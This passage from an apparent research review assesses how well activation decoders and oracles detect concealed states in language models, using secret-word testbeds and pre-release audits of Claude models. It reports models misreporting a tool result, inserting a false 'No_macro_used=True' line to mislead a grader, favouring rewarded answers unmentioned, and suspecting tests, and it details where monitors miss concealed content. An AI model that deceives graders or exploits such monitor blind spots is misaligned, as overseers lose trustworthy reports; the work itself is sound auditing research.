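NLAs can also find a secret word that doesn't appear in the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs trained on four original models to twelve copies of those models that had each learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow". When the copies processed identical text, the NLAs' descriptions named a copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Because all twelve copies had learned to hint, the test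 doesn't show whether NLAs would also do worse on strict subjects.

The activations may differ because strict subjects use the word less, rather than because they conceal it internally, since a model needs the word to write a hint but not to refuse. The clean-model oracle's rankings partly support this explanation. On demands, the oracle ranked the secret word higher than on unrelated prompts for three of the strict subjects in the table and lower for the other two, so there may have been little to find. On neutral replies, it ranked all five words higher than on unrelated prompts, though seldom high enough to name them, which suggests that a faint signal remained.

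Another measurement suggests that the strict subject's activations had not simply lost the word. The researchers applied the logit lens to the average activation difference between each subject and the original model. On neutral replies, "flag" ranked about 4,600th in the strict subject and about 35,500th in the cooperative one, but the clean-model oracle never found "flag" in the strict subject and found it 63 percent of the time in the cooperative one. The lens is a crude guide, however. It ranked "book" about 98,000th out of 152,000 tokens in a cooperative subject from which the oracle recovered the word 98 percent of the time.

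Linear probes identified the word a subject was hiding with over 98 percent accuracy on every kind of prompt. This result alone is weak evidence, because the training and test data included activations from the same subjects, and a probe could have learned to recognise each subject by some other feature. The researchers also report that probes fitted to one kind of subject transferred well to the other. This is better evidence that strict subjects still carry information about the word. Running both kinds of subject on the same written hint would help show whether this information is weaker in strict subjects or just harder for the oracle to use.

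AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) shows a similar pattern. Activation-based tools were less useful on the KTO models, which also confessed less often than the imitation-trained models.

### Oracles trained on the suspect model

The oracle trained on the leaf subject was the worst of those tested at reading that subject, though it might be expected to be the best. On hints from the cooperative subject trained only on secret-keeping data, the clean-model oracle named "leaf" 90 percent of the time, other-word oracles 49 percent on average, and the own-word oracle 14 percent. The order was the same for all five words. Counting close associates such as "tree" as correct raised the own-word oracles' average from 35 to 51 percent, still below the clean-model oracle's 99 percent.

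The loss depended on which word appeared in the oracle's training. The researchers trained a subject to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and compared the probabilities that different oracles gave each word. On hints, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" about a fifth of the probability that the clean-model oracle gave it, and "moon" three-quarters as much. The moon oracle gave "moon" less than half the clean-model oracle's probability and "leaf" slightly more than the clean-model oracle did. The loss therefore comes from the oracle, and other oracles can still read the same activations.

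The oracles were worse at reading other words than the results on hints suggest. On neutral replies, other-word oracles found only 4 percent of the words in cooperative subjects trained solely on secret-keeping data, while the clean-model oracle found 68 percent. Much of the other-word oracles' success on hints may have come from the hints themselves. Training an oracle on these subjects seems to have removed most of its ability to read any secret word from activations alone, and even more of its ability to read its own word.

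A likely cause is that the trace of the secret word was always present in training but never useful. If a subject's activations contain a trace of "leaf" whatever the topic, an oracle trained on them encounters it throughout training. The correct answers concern other things, such as the tone of a text or nearby words, so training rewards the oracle for ignoring the trace. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the effect of adding ordinary chat supports it. For four of the five words, the added chat greatly weakened the trace on unrelated prompts, as measured by the logit lens. Own-word oracles then found 66 percent of the words on hints, up from 35 percent without the chat.

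An NLA trained on a suspect model could develop a similar blind spot. Anything present to the same degree in every activation is part of the average activation, so the reconstructor can learn to add it even if the description never mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA did sometimes reveal the hidden motive of the model it was trained on, perhaps because that motive was more active in some texts than in others.

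### Finding a word and reporting it

An oracle that doesn't name the word may have failed to find it, or may have found it without reporting it. In the second case, another method might extract the word from the oracle. The researchers conclude that own-word oracles mostly fail in the second way.

They fitted linear probes to the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the subject was hiding. At layer 33, near the output, the probes were about 93 percent accurate on hints for oracles trained on secret-keeping subjects, compared with 94 percent for the clean-model oracle and 20 percent for guessing.

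This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers averaged the activations over the oracle's written answer. If an oracle always answered "tree" for the leaf subject, a probe could identify the subject from that word alone. The probes were even more accurate at layer 4 (about 98 percent), although the researchers state that they inserted the subject's activations at the oracle's layer 18. A probe at layer 4 could therefore only have used the text of the prompt and the answer.

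In a stronger test, the researchers removed the weights that training had added to the own-word oracle, from six layers at a time, and measured how much probability it gave the secret word on hints. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words, by factors of about 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the clean-model oracle's 0.76. For "leaf" it rose from 0.14 to about 0.29, less than half the clean-model oracle's 0.63.

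Removing weights can't add information about the subject, so the oracle must already have received information it wasn't reporting. Each figure comes from only 20 replies, and some of that information may have come from hints in the text. The test still shows that part of the failure happens inside the oracle.

The logit lens shows in which layers the word is lost. In the early layers, oracles trained on secret-keeping subjects ranked the word about as highly as the clean-model oracle did. From around the middle of the network, they ranked it lower, and the gap grew sharply towards the output. Near the output, the median rank of "leaf" on cooperative hints was 3 in the clean-model oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle.

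The oracle's confidence was little help in detecting this failure. In one representative case, the leaf oracle gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. With strict subjects, oracles trained on secret-keeping subjects concentrated their probability on fewer words than the clean-model oracle did, and they were nearly certain of their answers on demands, where they never found the word. With cooperative subjects, results were mixed, and own-word oracles were less certain than the clean-model oracle on hints, demands and thinking prompts.

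Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles and found that their numerical confidence ratings gave no useful signal. One gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong.

A clean-model oracle's written answer can also miss information that its word probabilities contain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* had four oracles score each of 20 possible secret words instead of writing an answer. Accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled for at least one. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the right answer. Part of the gain may come from having only 20 options, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret would not have such a list.

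### Why a clean-model score covers neither case

Suppose an auditor validates a clean-model oracle on cooperative subjects and measures 94 percent recall on hints. If the suspect model behaves like a strict subject, the same oracle finds the word 44 percent of the time on hints and never on demands, because it is reading different states from those it was validated on.

The auditor can instead train a new oracle on the suspect model, which leaves the states it reads unchanged. Recall on hints then falls to 35 percent, even when the suspect model is cooperative. Karvonen and colleagues used only oracles trained on clean models, so their scores don't cover this case.

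Testing the new oracle on freshly planted secrets might not reveal the problem. The oracle trained on the cooperative leaf subject without ordinary chat would pass a test on the moon subject's hints, where every other-word oracle found the word at least 77 percent of the time, but it would still miss "leaf" 86 percent of the time. To detect this failure, the auditor would need to test the oracle on the suspect model's own secret, which the auditor doesn't yet know. An auditor with access to the original model can avoid this problem by using the clean-model oracle, but that oracle may misread a model whose representations have drifted.

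### Limits of the experiment

The results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and five common words. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so the results can't show how much the blind spots would vary if the same training were repeated. Own-word scores for "leaf" and "moon" are also missing for the strict subjects trained partly on ordinary chat.

A secret word is also much simpler than a hidden goal. Each of the five words is a single token, so an oracle can fail by giving that token low probability. A goal can be described in many ways, which might make it harder for an oracle to suppress but also harder to find. The word is artificial too, and a goal that emerged over long training might leave a less constant trace.

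The oracles were trained with the original recipe, and no one has shown whether the later changes by Bauer and colleagues would prevent concept-specific blind spots. If the constant-trace explanation is right, training one oracle on many subjects with different secrets might help, because no single word would be present throughout training.

The most important limit for auditors is that strict subjects learned only to refuse in text, so the large gap between them and cooperative subjects arose without any pressure to evade a decoder. That gap shows that recall can vary greatly even within a cooperative testbed, but it doesn't measure the effect of training against a monitor. Measuring that effect would require training some subjects against a reader of their activations and comparing them with otherwise identical subjects.

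## Checking decoders on states nobody planted

Auditors of production models seldom have a planted answer to check a decoder's reading against, so they have to judge the reading by whatever else they can learn about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they audited Claude models before release, applying NLAs to behaviour that had arisen in ordinary training. Their cases are evidence that decoders can read some unspoken states that nobody planted, but the independent support for the readings varies considerably.

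### Three cases from audits of Claude

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted language names in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

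This pattern made them suspect faulty fine-tuning examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples in the training data. This is strong confirmation because the training data doesn't depend on the NLA, although only retraining without those examples would show directly that they caused the switching. But a model about to write in Russian isn't hiding its guess about the user, so the case is little help with concealed states.

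A misreported tool result comes closer to deception. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each learned feature contributes to a particular output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

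The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The graphs show where the number came from, but not whether the model meant to mislead. The conclusion that the model had no such plan depends on the absence of earlier references to deception, which is informative only if the NLA would usually have detected a plan.

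The clearest case of apparent concealment comes from Anthropic's system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The code shows that the line is false, but the only evidence that the model was thinking about a grader comes from the NLA.

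Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar reasoning in Opus 4.6 with an artificial task. They asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token of the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, which is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer. But the behaviour was fragile and did not reappear through the public interface to the model, and a test on Opus 4.6 can't confirm what Mythos Preview was computing in a different task.

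These cases can't establish a success rate. In the language and tool cases, the auditors knew where to apply the NLA because the behaviour already looked odd. Nobody knows how many other transcripts contained unspoken reasoning that the descriptions left out.

### Testing a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers can test a decoder even when they can't observe the state it describes. They change the model's situation in a way that should strengthen or weaken a belief, then check whether the decoder's readings change in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. Auditors care about this belief because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

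For each transcript, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another model judge whether each description indicated awareness of a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97 percent of them.

Anthropic first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The flag rate was 16 percent on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It was below 1 percent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai and 4 percent for the coding controls described earlier.

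The difference is in the expected direction, but some of it may come from the text itself. For example, the description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness. A model can recognise a benchmark's style without concluding that it is being tested, and a decoder could recover that style through text inversion.

The researchers also altered the model's activations directly. They computed the average difference between activations on prompts that announced a test and on matched prompts that did not, then added or subtracted this difference during six evaluations. Adding it raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six, and subtracting it lowered the rate. But they changed activations at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected the inserted vector itself. That would make this partly another test on a planted state.

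The third manipulation made the prompts more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Across eleven evaluations, the rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same, though several differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting a prompt also removes its benchmark format, so a decoder that only described the format would show the same fall.

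The three results are more convincing together than separately because their weaknesses differ. Benchmark style can't easily explain why changing activations has an effect when the prompts stay the same, and an inserted vector can't explain the difference between tests and real conversations.

### Why the readings don't give recall

A little algebra shows what such manipulations can establish. Let *a* be the share of transcripts in which the model suspects a test, *r* the NLA's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of transcripts it flags is then

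$$m = a\,r + (1-a)\,f$$

If *r* and *f* stay fixed, *m* rises with *a* whenever *r* is greater than *f*. Readings that change with the manipulations therefore show that the NLA flags suspicious states more often than others, but many values of recall would produce the same pattern. The table shows the recall implied by the 26 percent rate on SWE-bench Verified, assuming the 4 percent false alarm rate from the coding controls.

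| Share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test | Implied recall |
|---|---|
| 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 26% |

Recall could be as low as 26 percent, or lower still if recognising the benchmark's style causes extra false alarms.

The blackmail evaluation lets us partly check the NLA, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. In this simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The model wrote about its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Sampling partly explains the gap, since the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the researchers read NLA descriptions for only 50 from each. If 1 percent of a transcript's tokens carried a readable trace of suspicion, 50 random tokens would include at least one of them only about 39 percent of the time. But the NLA's descriptions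 also failed to mention the suspicion at tokens right next to where the model wrote it, where it should have been easy to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the rates as relative measures for comparing evaluations or conditions. Even these comparisons require recall to be similar across conditions. If a model represented its suspicion in a form the NLA couldn't decode, the readings might not change under realistic prompts, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't suspicious.

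Researchers can test some explanations of unplanted behaviour by measuring their consequences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a specific edit to a prompt would change how often a model shows some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. For example, one claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether the model misstates the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. This method provides known answers without planting anything, and the false claims are plausible because an investigator had thought them worth testing. The method covers only causes that an edit can change and effects that appear in behaviour, which would leave out a plan that the model has not yet acted on.

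### False claims in NLA descriptions

A reading is also less useful if the decoder often invents things. NLA descriptions frequently contain confabulations, or fluent but false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* checked the claims of four released NLAs against the original texts and found that between 76 and 93 percent were unsupported or contradicted. One of its examples is a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name but supplied three wrong names.

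The same descriptions were informative enough that a judge model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. The theme of a description is much more reliable than its details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about people or other entities and 24 percent of its claims about details.

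The checks behind these rates compare an NLA's descriptions with the text, so they don't measure how often the NLA is wrong about a model's beliefs. A correct report of an unspoken suspicion, which is the kind of claim an auditor is looking for, would count as unsupported because the text doesn't contain it. The high rates are a reason to distrust an isolated claim about hidden reasoning, but they can't show whether it is false.

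Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they give more weight to repeated themes. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could lower recall on concealed states. In the tool case, the references to deception appeared at a single token, so a rule that required repetition would have discarded them.

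Decoders can also omit content that is present. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained small models on template texts so that the true content was known. Linear probes could recover some facts from the activations 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. These models were not trained to conceal anything, so even without concealment, a fact's absence from the verbalizer's output is weak evidence that it is absent from the activations.

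### Whether the reconstruction score can give a warning

An NLA produces a reconstruction error for every activation, but a high error is poor evidence that any single claim is wrong. Deleting true claims worsens the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, yet the results are so noisy for individual transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". In Denamganaï's experiment, a light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as changing one claim to a false one. An alarm based on this error would therefore be much more sensitive to wording than to false claims.

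*Train the Model, Not the Reader* altered 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA one at a time and found that reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the method also missed a topic known to be in the activation in most cases. Even so, reconstruction error would not reveal most false details.

Zhang and Turner show that NLAs with similar reconstruction scores can differ widely in accuracy. They started one NLA from deliberately false summaries and another from normal ones. After training, the first reached an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70, but only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent of the second's. The scores were probably close partly because both NLAs described the last token correctly. A third NLA, started from summaries of only the end of the text, reached 0.67. An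 auditor with only these three scores would have little reason to prefer the second NLA.

There is also a mathematical limit on what the score can register. Suppose a description *z* leaves several activations possible, and let *μ*(*z*) be their average. Since all activations have length one, the squared error of a guess *u* is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. The best guess points in the direction of *μ*(*z*), which gives an expected error of

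$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* illustrates this with four equally likely directions, north, south, east and west. A description that correctly narrows them to north or south halves the possibilities, but the average of north and south is zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description. Informative and uninformative descriptions can therefore get the same score. When the researchers trained NLAs with a different reward that does register such information, the share of unsupported claims fell from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma-3-12B and from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, though most claims were still unsupported.

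The score might work better as a warning that a whole activation is unusual. Engineers often use autoencoders this way, assuming that a network trained on normal data will rebuild abnormal data less accurately. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, notes that powerful autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal inputs well, and advises against treating reconstruction error as the probability that an input is abnormal. NLAs consist of whole language models, so they are probably powerful enough for this caution to apply.

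A high reconstruction error is still a good reason to distrust an NLA's description, but a low error is only weak evidence that the description captures concealed content, especially if that content makes up a small part of the activation. Researchers could test whether the error helps flag missed secrets by comparing reconstruction errors for planted secrets that the NLA finds with those for secrets it misses. If the errors were similar, they would be useless for this purpose.

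### What a more informative test would have to establish

When a decoder fails on a state, researchers need to show that the content was still there and that the model was using it. A new probe can show that the content was there, as in the experiment with template texts. To show that the model was using it, researchers have to change the content and see whether behaviour changes. The result can depend on the layer, because content can be readable at one layer while the behaviour depends mostly on another. An NLA revealed that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and adding a vector for "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. But replacing the whole activation at the same token with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

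Researchers should also confirm the state independently of the procedure that created it. Denamganaï suggests having a judge examine how the altered model continues a text. He also cites Cooney and colleagues, who found that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. So a decoder that finds no hidden belief in such a model might be right.

Researchers need to report results separately for each degree of concealment. The clean-model oracle's success rates on hints were 94 percent for cooperative subjects and 44 percent for strict ones. At those rates, a testbed with 90 cooperative subjects and 10 strict ones would give a pooled score of 89 percent, which mostly reflects the mix of subjects. An auditor would need recall and false alarm rates for subjects that have no reason to hide anything, for subjects that refuse or lie in text, and for subjects whose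 training penalised readable activations. Each group should perform the hidden behaviour about equally well, so that differences in recall don't just reflect how well the subjects learned it.

Before anyone sees the answers, researchers should fix the decoder and every related choice, including the layer, the tokens, the wording of questions, the threshold and the point at which training stops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question moved their activation oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In the reward-bias benchmark, their NLA's references to the hidden motive rose sharply halfway through training for reasons they don't understand, so stopping at the best point would have exaggerated its ability. Their grading of audit reports is a better example, because they adjusted the grader on 22 reports they had marked by hand, then froze it and applied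 it to every run.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. Two methods that each miss 20 percent of concealed states will both miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but the full 20 percent if they fail on the same states. An NLA's reconstructor is a poor check on its verbalizer because the two were trained together. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, such pairs developed private codes made up of false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. Reconstruction depended far less on those statements when the researchers substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Evidence from training data or measured behaviour is more independent, as in the language-switching case.

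Researchers should also run the same test on a monitor that reads only the transcript, since a decoder adds nothing if the text already reveals the answer. Denamganaï proposes changing a model's activations while keeping the transcript identical, so that a text-only monitor could do no better than chance. But researchers would have to check that the altered activations are still realistic. Otherwise, a decoder might fail on them only because they are unlike anything the model would produce.

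### Whether a difficult testbed would still be too artificial

A sceptic could object that a testbed designed to be hard to read is planted too. It contains only the kinds of difficulty its designers thought of, and a model shaped by real training might be hard to read in other ways. A high score on the testbed would then have the same weakness as a high score on Taboo.

This is correct about estimating recall, but a harder testbed can still rule out some claims about a decoder. If the decoder misses content that the model demonstrably holds and uses, it doesn't read all such states. If it finds that content, at least one known way of failing becomes less likely. Tests on cooperative subjects can't show either, because they don't include these harder cases.

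Researchers could also reduce the problem by including several kinds of difficulty and keeping some out of the decoder's development. The drop in recall from familiar to unfamiliar kinds would give a rough idea of what to expect from a kind nobody has thought of. The number of kinds matters more for this estimate than the number of models. If a decoder did well on all five kinds kept back, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of kinds it can't read would be about 45 percent, even if those five were a random sample of the kinds that real training produces. They would not be a random sample, since researchers can only include difficulties they know how to recognise.
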